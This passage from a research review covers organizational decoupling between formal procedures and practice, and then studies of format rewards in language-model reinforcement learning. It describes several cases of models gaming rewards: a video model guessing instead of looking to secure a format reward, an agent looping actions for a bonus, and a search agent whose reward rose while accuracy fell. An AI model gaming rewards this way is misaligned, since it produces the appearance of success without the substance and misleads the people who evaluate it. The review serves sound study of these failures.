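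Such rules are general, so they often don't fit the specific work. A standard treatment, for example, may make little sense for a particular patient. Enforcing every rule would do harm, and inspecting closely would produce a public record of violations. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations avoid these problems by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting the actual work vary. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and turn inspection into a ceremony. Accreditors, boards and government agencies cooperate by taking credentials at face value.

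Form can separate from substance in an organization even when people work well and in good faith. Meyer and Rowan stress that people in such organizations often coordinate informally and do their best to make things work. On this view, a surgical team might tick the identity check without reading the words aloud and still have confirmed informally that it has the right patient. In the multitask model, by contrast, a neglected task gets less effort.

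Meyer and Rowan also expect decoupling to be more common where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker's procedures have to serve production to some extent. The results of schools and hospitals are harder to judge, so their survival depends more on looking the way people expect. Meyer and Rowan give examples and propose experiments, such as testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, but they don't test the prediction themselves.

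These theories assume that whoever makes the rules wants people to follow them. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* disputes this, arguing that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting only ceremonial adoption. Kerr similarly listed hypocrisy as a cause of bad reward systems, since some rewarders may be getting exactly the behavior they want.

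Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied the motives behind decoupling in 17 multinational companies. They matched the companies in pairs and threes by industry and region, choosing ones that differed in how fully they carried out their social responsibility policies. From 359 interviews inside and outside the companies, they distinguish "faking it" from "muddling through". Managers deliberately faked compliance when outsiders could not see what the company did. When outsiders' demands conflicted, gaps between policy and practice arose unplanned, depending on how far managers agreed about what was expected. Because the companies were chosen for their differences, the study cannot show how common either pattern is. It does suggest that a falsely ticked box is weak evidence that someone meant to deceive.

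### Two kinds of gap, and the audit of records

A team can also follow a procedure faithfully and get nothing from it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, therefore distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a procedure but does not carry it out, as when someone ticks "site confirmed" although nobody confirmed the site. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the procedure, but the procedure does little to achieve its purpose, as when the whole team stops to confirm an item that has no bearing on the patient's safety.

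Bromley and Powell argue that demands for accountability and transparency press organizations to do what their policies require. They also argue that means–ends decoupling, in which organizations carry out policies that have little connection to their goals, has become the more widespread and more consequential form of decoupling. They expect it to make organizations more complicated, keep them constantly reforming and divert resources from their main goals. Closer monitoring could then make a hospital's records more truthful without making its patients safer.

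In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described one way this happens. Auditors can seldom examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's system for controlling the work, and end up checking records of earlier checks. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites his suggestion that one sign of decoupling is a new office for dealing with auditors. People then carry out the audit and answer the auditors' questions, but the audit is only loosely connected to the organization's purpose. Power also thought that auditing could spread through an organization until employees adopted its values, even where this did not improve performance or even undermined it.

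Bromley and colleagues studied both forms of decoupling in the strategic plans of charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They drew a random sample from 7,106 organizations, contacted 264 and interviewed the leaders of 200. Of these, 93 had a plan or were writing their first. Leaders used the term "strategic plan" for very different things, and their reasons for having one ranged from a funder's requirement to a consultant's chance suggestion. Some plans had no real effect on the work, while others became routine without fitting the organization's priorities. A count of plans would have shown almost none of these differences. The random sample is a strength, but the evidence is mostly what directors said in interviews of 90 to 150 minutes.

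Researchers can test these theories against measured outcomes by studying environmental certification. The ISO 14001 standard requires a company to have a system for managing its effects on the environment, but does not set a limit on its pollution. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared certified and uncertified facilities in 2011 and found no significant difference in environmental performance overall. Facilities that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, while those that implemented it poorly did not differ significantly from uncertified ones. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the firms with poor implementation had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

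The pattern suggests policy–practice decoupling, because good implementation should not have helped if the standard were useless even when followed. But the comparison is not an experiment, and well-run facilities may implement the standard properly and pollute less for other reasons. Either way, a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which facilities implement the standard well.

### When a ceremony becomes practice

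One objection to all of these theories is that they treat an empty procedure as a final state, when it may gain substance over time. Critics can hold an organization to a public commitment. A procedure adopted for show also needs people to run it, and some of them may take it seriously.

András Tilcsik's 2010 field study followed a government agency in a post-communist country that at first adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show. But the new staff who ran the system believed in it, and as their influence grew, the agency's practice moved toward the policy. In another 2010 study, Tim Hallett watched a new principal at an American elementary school begin to enforce accountability rules that had been mostly nominal. Practice moved toward the rules there too, but the change upset teachers' established ways of working and led to considerable turmoil.

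These cases show that a gap can close, but not how often it does. They also concern only the gap between policy and practice. A budgeting system that everyone uses may still allocate money badly, and Power's account of auditing suggests that employees can come to believe in a procedure that does not help. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) therefore urges researchers on corporate responsibility to shift from studying whether companies carry out their programs to studying what the programs do for society and the environment.

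### Who should tick without checking

For surgical checklists, the theories give different answers:

| Explanation | Who should tick without checking | Measurement under which it should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask incentives | Staff short of time, especially on items that take long to do | Managers reward or punish tick rates and cannot see the checks |
| Legitimacy | Teams whose list came from outside and fits their work badly, even if nobody rewards ticks | Accreditors accept records, and managers avoid direct observation |
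| Audit as ritual | Departments under frequent audit | Auditors read the paperwork, which gets fuller while the checks stay the same |
| Means–ends decoupling | Nobody, necessarily: the checks take place but don't help | Observers count completed checks and nobody measures complications or deaths |

Comparing records with recordings can reveal false ticks, but it can't distinguish between the first three explanations, which all predict them. Changing the rewards would help separate incentives from legitimacy. If a hospital stops rewarding high tick rates, the multitask model predicts fewer false ticks, while Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that they continue as long as outsiders expect a complete sheet. Extra time for the checks should reduce false ticks if the cause is competition for effort, but do much less if staff consider the list a formality. If ceremonies tend to become practice,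 the gap between records and practice should narrow as staff who trained with the checklist replace those who did not. Campbell's law instead predicts that the gap widens for as long as the tick rate remains a target.

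## Training experiments that add, remove or isolate a format reward

According to the reward arithmetic, a model rewarded only for form should learn the form quickly and then stop. Several groups have tested this, and form-only training does stall early, but scores on mathematics tests first rise by an amount the arithmetic does not predict. Most of these results date from 2025, when researchers were trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 on small open models, and work from 2026 has changed how some of them should be interpreted.

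### Rewarding the box and nothing else

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, on 17,000 competition problems. One run gave a response 1 point for a correct answer, and another gave it 1 point for valid mathematical notation inside a box, whether or not the answer was correct. Under the second rule, `\boxed{1}` passed on any question and `\boxed{x +* 2}` failed. The two runs improved together for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run barely changed, even past step 100.

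The researchers repeated the comparison on other models. The scores below are averages over MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two harder tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The last column is the gain from format-only training divided by the gain from correctness training.

| Model | Before | Format only | Correctness | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
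| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

AIME has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves these averages by 1.1 points, and the gap for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is only 1.4. The 8.3-point gap for OctoThinker is harder to dismiss. Format-only training raised that model's MATH500 score from 31.0% to 59.0%, close to the 64.6% from correctness training. Its AIME score stayed at 3.3%, or one question, while correctness training raised it to 16.7%. Learning the form seems to have helped the model with problems it could nearly solve already, but not with the hard ones.

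Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ran a similar experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems. They rewarded any response in which the grader could read a final answer, whether or not the answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 65.0% with this format reward, and to 73.6% with a correctness reward. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 17.6% to 28.7% with the format reward and to 35.9% with the correctness reward.

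Training with the correctness reward also made the model box its answers more often, and by more than format-only training did. The share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer was 60% before training, 94% after format-only training and 100% after correctness training. Part of the remaining difference between the two rewards could therefore still come from format. But Wang and colleagues also trained on a single problem, where the two rewards produced similar shares of boxed answers, and the model trained with the correctness reward still scored 7.4 points higher on MATH500.

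### Why boxing answers improves mathematics

For this model, the rise to 65.0% must come mostly from responses that now contain a correct answer and did not before, rather than from the model putting answers it already had where the extractor looks. Wang and colleagues used a second model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. The untrained model scored 35.8% on this check, almost the same as its 36.0% from the ordinary grader, so few of its correct answers were outside the box.

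Repetition is a more likely explanation. The untrained model repeated itself at the end of up to about 40% of its MATH500 responses, which may have kept it from reaching a final answer. The share was about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2% for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model can't earn a reward for a readable answer while it keeps repeating itself, so a format reward teaches it to finish. This is a real improvement, since a reader would also prefer a response that ends, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

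Other ways of changing the model's usual behavior worked about as well. Wang and colleagues removed the task reward and trained for 20 steps on only a term that encourages varied output, and MATH500 accuracy reached 63.4%. Without any training, one worked example in the prompt raised accuracy to 59.0%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reported gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed those from such prompting.

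A different habit turned up in the 7-billion-parameter model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained it with several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. After 300 steps, the gains on MATH500 from a starting score of 49.4% were:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
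| Agreement with a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 point half the time | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

The format reward finishes last, behind the random reward, but it was ahead at step 150, when the format run was at 71.4% and the random run at 65.0%. The format run must therefore have lost about 8 points in the second half of training. An experiment that stopped at step 150 would have reported a much more favorable result for the format reward.

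Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in ordinary prose. Under every uninformative reward, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. By step 150 of the run with the format reward, the model had switched from prose to code on 152 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on them had risen from 23.7% to 78.3%. This gain makes up 83 of the 110 additional problems it solved.

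To test whether the code mattered, the researchers changed the reward so that a response also had to avoid the word "python". The format reward then no longer improved the model, but the correctness reward still did. This is the strongest causal evidence in these studies, because the gain disappeared when the researchers blocked its suspected cause. The result also fits the trait hitchhiking account, in which training spreads a habit that is not part of the reward.

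It also explains the differences between model families. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% in prose. A format reward alone made this model worse. When the reward also excluded Python, the model gained 8.9 points. Most of the Llama models wrote no code, so uninformative rewards had no such habit to amplify, and these models generally gained little or got worse. Simply making Qwen2.5-Math-7B open with a sentence about solving the problem in Python raised its score by 15.0 points, slightly more than the format reward did. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

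### What 2026 added to the explanation

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed the random-reward result to the algorithm rather than the model. GRPO limits, or clips, how far one update can change a token's probability. The effects of a random reward should average out to zero, but the revision shows that clipping leaves a small push toward whatever the model was already likely to write. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include uninformative rewards as a control. This is sensible, because a gain from a new reward is weak evidence for that reward if a random one does as well.

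Clipping probably does not explain the gains from format rewards. Xin and colleagues updated the model once per batch, which in theory leaves nothing to clip, and in a further run they turned clipping off. In that run, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarded for format and medium-length responses, reached 55.0%, compared with 56.8% in the ordinary setup and 36.6% before training. Unlike a random reward, a format reward consistently favors some responses over others.

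Memorization is another possible explanation, since the Qwen models may have seen the test questions before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling memorized answers, and locates the switch in particular layers of the network. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This test seems too broad, because a model that merely stopped repeating itself would also get such questions right.

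Newer tests give only a partial answer. Xin and colleagues used three tests that they consider free of leaks, two of them released after the Qwen2.5 models. The average score rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with format-only training and to 16.3% with correctness training, so memory can't explain all of the gain. On AIME 2025 alone, the two rewards tied at 16.7%, or five questions out of 30. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for the correctness reward on the same competition, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With so few questions, both results could easily be partly luck.

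### A penalty for leaving out the box

These experiments replaced the correctness reward with a format reward. Developers usually combine the two, and Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that this can do harm. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no format reward. In the comparison, any response that broke the required format, such as putting the answer in a box, got −1.

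In the penalized runs, Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that followed the format poorly, soon wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and then training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start and did well for a while, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. The researchers show this as training curves and give no final scores for these runs. With the standard reward, the average score over six tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

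Zeng and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss of exploration, because the penalty discourages many early responses that are correct but badly formatted. The reward values support this explanation. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so the penalized scheme is equivalent to one that gives 2 for a correct answer in good format, 1 for a wrong answer in good format and 0 for anything else. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's equal weighting gives the same rewards, except that a correct answer in bad format gets 1 instead of 0.

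A group of eight responses might contain one correct boxed answer, four wrong boxed answers and three responses without a box. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.89, each wrong boxed answer gets +0.38, and each response without a box gets −1.13. Training therefore reinforces the four wrong answers even though the group contains a correct one. With Mistral's small format reward of 0.1, each wrong boxed answer would get −0.24.

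### Guessing to keep the format reward

The clearest case of a format reward changing a model's behavior comes from a video model. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about long videos by looking at a few frames, then requesting more from the part that seemed relevant. Each request must follow a fixed syntax. They first taught the model this syntax with 2,392 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO.

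When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped requesting frames and answered immediately, even if it had to guess. He and colleagues explain that an immediate answer safely earned the format reward, while every action risked a syntax error and a reward of zero.

As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose a blind guess is right 20% of the time and an answer after three actions is right 45% of the time, but each action has a 10% chance of a syntax error that forfeits the entire reward. The chance of completing all three actions without an error is about 73%.

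| Format reward | Guess at once | Use three actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

Looking at the video is the best choice until the format reward reaches about 0.47. Above that, the model does better not to look, because it stands to lose more reward from a typing mistake than from not having the answer.

He and colleagues dropped the format reward. The model still had to follow the format, because a malformed action ends the attempt and rules out the accuracy reward. Without the format reward, a model trained only on the training set of Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about films, scored 56.1% on that test. For the version with the format reward, they show the decline in actions but report no accuracy figure in the text, so the effect on accuracy is unclear.

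They also tried rewarding the actions themselves. A bonus for any action, whatever the outcome, led the model to call the same one in a loop while its reasoning broke down into repeated text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped the collapse, but some of the actions made no sense. The model would decide in its reasoning to look at one stretch of video and then request another. A rule-based check that gives such attempts zero reward improved both accuracy and consistency. When the bonus grew with the number of turns, training collapsed whether or not the bonus required a correct answer. That requirement removes the reward for form on wrong answers, but the model can still be rewarded for padding when its answer is correct.

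### Where the reward for form helped

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, report the opposite result. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a dispatcher that can reason about a question, send it to one of several combinations of models and tools, read the response and repeat. The reward combined a format term, an outcome term and a penalty for choosing an unsuitable model. The format term penalized departures from the required structure and tool-call syntax. The full system averaged 59.4% over ten tests, seven of them on tasks outside its training data, compared with 53.3% when trained without the format reward.

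The dispatcher is a small model that gets its best answers by calling larger models and tools, so nearly everything it does well depends on using the right syntax. This leaves few correct answers to penalize for bad form. Like the models in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments with GDPO, the dispatcher has to learn an unfamiliar notation.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used an additive format reward on a far larger scale, training a base model with a trillion parameters. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right thinking and answer tags, the same equal weights as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage of training, so equal weights can still produce a strong model. They did no trillion-parameter run without the format reward, so nobody knows whether it helped.

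Tang and colleagues ran all their ablations on the smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, to save computing, and there they compared two versions of the format reward. Responses grew without limit under one version while the reward stayed flat, but the model learned to stop properly under the other. Both versions rewarded form, so the difference lay in what exactly each rule required. A rule that a response can satisfy without ending doesn't reward stopping, the part of good form that had most of the effect in the small Qwen models.

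### What could reconcile these results

Whether a format reward helps depends on more than how well the model already knows the format. Llama-3.1-8B and the dispatcher in *Atlas* both had a format to learn, but the reward harmed Llama and helped the dispatcher. Two differences could explain this. First, the dispatcher started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so it probably produced well-formed responses often enough to learn from them. Second, the box around a mathematics answer only makes grading easier. A base model can solve the problem and omit the box, and a heavy penalty then trains it away from a correct solution. A tool call that doesn't parse, by contrast, returns nothing, so penalizing it discourages little that was worth keeping.

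If a model already knows the format well, it has less to learn from a format reward, and there is more room for side effects. The video model had learned its syntax from examples, and the format reward then mainly rewarded caution. Its actions needed correct syntax as much as the dispatcher's did, but it also had an easy way to produce well-formed output without using the tools. One therefore has to ask both whether the tools need the format and whether the model can collect the reward by avoiding them.

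As Zhou and colleagues derived, a model learns mostly from the format reward when correct answers are rare. OctoThinker's AIME score, which did not change under format-only training, fits this. Tang and colleagues started with relatively easy problems and moved to harder ones later, which may partly explain why weighting format and correctness equally did no visible damage. By the time correct answers became rare, the model had already learned the tags, and nearly every response would have earned the same format point.

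The size of the format reward matters most when form and substance conflict, as they do in the video task. He and colleagues blame a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward. The invented numbers above suggest that one a tenth that size might have been harmless, but the paper does not report a run with a smaller reward. This reconciliation fits the results, but it rests on comparing models, tasks and algorithms that differ in many other ways, because nobody has yet varied reward size, difficulty and familiarity in the same experiment.

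### What single runs leave open

These papers mostly report one training run for each reward, and results can vary widely between runs by chance. When Shao and colleagues repeated their random-reward training without clipping under different random seeds, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others. A 6-point difference, like the one in *Atlas*, could come from the format reward or from chance. Five or more runs per setting would show which, and Liu and colleagues averaged five for GDPO.

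The untrained model's score is uncertain too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 49.4% on MATH500 according to Shao and colleagues, 50.8% or 61.7% according to Xin and colleagues, depending on how they sampled its answers, and 63.6% according to Zeng and colleagues. These scores span 14.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain that Shao and colleagues attribute to the format reward. Comparing two trained models from the same paper is safer than comparing either with the untrained model, though the result can still be biased toward whichever reward the researchers tuned their settings for. Wang and colleagues also report the checkpoint with the best average on the test sets, which inflates the scores of every run, probably those of unstable runs most.

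A collapse is especially hard to interpret from one run. The sign of trouble in Llama-3.1-8B was that response length grew but accuracy did not, and Zeng and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral-7B on hard problems with no format reward. In Ring-Zero's ablations, training collapsed within about 800 steps because two pieces of software computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. A format penalty may have caused the Llama collapse by itself, or it may have triggered a collapse in a run that was already unstable, and the training curves would look much the same in both cases.

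## Re-scoring the outputs of released models

Researchers can measure the effect of answer format without training a model. They grade the responses of a base model and its trained successor with one answer extractor, then grade the same responses with another. Because the responses are identical both times, any change in the measured improvement must come from the extractors.

### One set of responses, several gains

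Lyu re-scored the outputs of publicly released models. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it answered 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The prompt required a single letter in a box. With an extractor that reads only boxed answers, the trained model scored 30.6 points higher than the base model.

Lyu then graded both models with a "fixed extractor" written for the study. It looks for a letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", and then in a few other places. With this extractor, the base model scored 78.4% and the trained model 88.2%, a gain of 9.8 points. Lyu calls the other 20.8 points of the gain measured with the original extractor the format gain. The format share is the format gain divided by that total gain, here 68%.

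The real gain is probably even smaller than 9.8 points. The fixed extractor counts a response as wrong when it finds no answer, which happened with 56 of the base model's responses and 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, another public extractor found the right letter, mostly where the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. When language models read the responses to 80 of the questions, they judged both models right 90% of the time. Nearly all of the 30.6 points may therefore be format gain.

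| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain on the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, then stated answers | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

### Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models

The full study covered seven pairs of models, eight tests and two prompts, with nine extractors copied from public code. The training was in mathematics, and the main question was how much of the improvement in other subjects was format gain. To answer it, Lyu used three multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and the broad knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Lyu counted a comparison only if the public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's responses, at similar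 rates for both models.

That left 46 comparisons from four pairs. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, so the format share was 82%. Lyu added up the gains before dividing so that comparisons with tiny gains could not distort the share. Including every readable comparison with a nonzero gain or loss lowers it to 75%.

After training, the models put their answers in a box more often. Among multiple-choice responses outside mathematics from which the fixed extractor could read an answer, 26.6% of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. The gap was wider on questions where neither model reached the token limit (34.7% against 81.9%), so responses cut off before the box do not explain it.

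The SimpleRL-Zoo models learned to box their answers without a separate format reward. A correctness reward can teach a model to use the box if the grader finds boxed answers more reliably than unboxed ones. A model can learn which form earns reward without intending to mislead, so boxing answers isn't evidence of deception.

The fixed extractor was Lyu's own, so its rules might have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%. They matched the extractor 98.6% of the time when it found a letter. They also often found a letter where the extractor had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person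 has read the responses.

### Where little of the gain is format

The 82% format share depends heavily on Lyu's choice of extractors. Two extractors that read only boxed answers account for 89% of the total gain used to calculate it, and their developers did not use them for these tests. With the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, the share was 56%.

The figure is also of little help in interpreting gains that developers have published. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 18.6 points on MMLU. On Lyu's responses from the same two models, with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor and 3.8 with the fixed one, while the score fell by 12.2 points with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. None of these results is close to the published gain, so dividing that gain between format and substance would require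 responses generated with the developers' own prompt and settings.

Lyu found almost no format gain on mathematics problems without answer options, which came from MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base and trained models both boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers. In the eight comparisons with a clear gain under a box-only extractor, the gain averaged 9.7 points with that extractor and 9.6 with the fixed one. Training therefore produced more correct answers in mathematics.

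The format share was also only 2% for the one larger pair with enough clear gains to analyze, Qwen2.5-32B before and after DAPO training. Before generating these responses, Lyu declared that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. When asked for a box, the 32-billion-parameter base model already used one in 99.2% of its multiple-choice responses outside mathematics, so training could do little to increase its use of boxes. But this pair also came from a different laboratory and used a different training method, so size may not explain the low share.

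A fixed extractor can also understate a trained model's accuracy. In a small trial with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers away from the places Lyu's extractor searched, and measured accuracy fell 19 points. Among the answers the extractor could find, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after.

### Base models measured too low

Re-scoring can't recover an answer that the model never gave, and the prompt can affect whether it gives one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested models with and without a chat template, the set of markers that shows a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers train chat models on such a template, but base models have usually had no training with it. On MATH500, the scores were:

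| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (chat) | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 72.8% | 72.2% |

If researchers train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template and its score rises from about 50% to 72%, the model has only returned to the score it would have had without the template. The rise could be mistaken for a large gain in mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on this model is this kind of recovery.

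In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4%, close to its score with the template. Adding the gains they reported gives about 63% with the format reward, 71% with the random reward and 79% with the correctness reward. Of these three, only the correctness reward lifts the model above the 72.2% it scores without the template. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran separate tests.

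New problems give better evidence that correctness rewards can teach more than a template. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. When rewarded for correct answers, with partial credit for close ones, the model scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards did not reliably improve its score.

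Chandak and colleagues checked whether seven popular papers on reinforcement learning had understated their models' starting scores. They compared each paper's score for the model before this training with the developer's official figure or a standardized evaluation, and most of the papers had reported lower scores. Some trained models scored below the official or standardized score for the original model. Possible causes of the low starting scores include answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and limits on response length.

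This is weaker evidence than re-scoring, because a better test setup might raise the trained model's score too and leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual responses, which would let others settle the question.

### Formatting first, better answers later

Some researchers have scored models they trained themselves in two ways. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the trained form, and lenient accuracy, which also accepts it outside that form. After they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, its strict accuracy on MATH500 rose by 13 points and its lenient accuracy by 3.

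Du and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training mainly strengthened features for what they call formatting scaffolding, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the marks around formulas. It also strengthened features for arithmetic operators.

To test whether these features caused the gain, Du and colleagues boosted them in the untrained model. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% reached after training. Lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that much of the early gain came from presentation, at least in this small model.

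Longer training had a larger effect, with lenient accuracy rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a related base model failed on its standard attempt but solved after training. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Training may therefore have made correct solutions more likely without adding new ones, which would still help a user who asks only once.

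In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model that mostly didn't use the required answer format scored 13% on MATH500. Training it to imitate examples raised this to 55%, and reinforcement learning to 65%. On GSM8K, where the base model already used the right format, it scored 83%. Imitation didn't change that score, but reinforcement learning raised it to 88%. The 5-point gain on GSM8K is better evidence of improved reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH500.

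### When the learned form helps a user

A model that reliably boxes its answer is more useful when a program has to read the answer, or when a person wants to find it quickly at the end of a long solution. When Lyu's prompt asked for a box on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, 69.5% of the trained models' readable responses contained one, compared with 45.4% of the base models'. Part of the format gain is therefore a real improvement in following instructions, though not in knowing the answer.

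The same habit is a problem when the user asks for a different format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to box its answers to GSM8K problems, then asked it to put them after four hash marks instead. Before training, the model used the hash marks as asked in 95% of its responses. After training, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the other. Almost all the responses that left out the hash marks used a box instead. But similar training with two data formats, JSON and XML, caused hardly any interference in a model that already handled both well.

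Chang and colleagues also had people check some of the responses. On GSM8K, a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 64.3 points under strict scoring but only 4.6 under lenient scoring. The estimated gain in correct answers from the human judgments was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear responses are counted, but the sampling error was large enough that there may have been no gain.

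A response in the requested format can still give the user the wrong answer. Chang and colleagues gave MATH500 problems to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to put its final answer after hash marks. In 67 of 500 responses, the model wrote the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks. In one case it worked out −50 but wrote 50 after the hash marks, so a program reading the answer from there would have received the wrong number.

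## Case reports of form gamed during training

Re-scoring shows what a finished model has learned. Several researchers have also described individual training runs in which the reward rose but the answers did not improve. They usually found the problem after noticing something odd and looking for the cause. These reports are good evidence of how a model can game a reward, but not of how often it happens.

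Some accounts are not based on an actual training run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), cited above by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, has a chapter on the familiar pattern of a format reward near 1 and accuracy near 0. The chapter explains the mechanism and sketches the two curves, but it names no model and gives no measured accuracy. The book's measured case comes later and involves a search agent.

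### A search agent rewarded for its habits

Verma trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

| Part | Computed from | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) | Word overlap between answer and reference | Adds 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | Overlap between answer and retrieved passages | Adds |
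| Cost | Number of searches and turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similarity between queries | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Malformed tool calls | Subtracts |

Only the last part is about format in the narrow sense, but a response can do well on any of the last four and still be wrong. For example, an agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the page scores well on grounding, cost and redundancy, even if its answer is wrong.

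Around step 500, the agent's average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000 it had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training score was about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the root cause.

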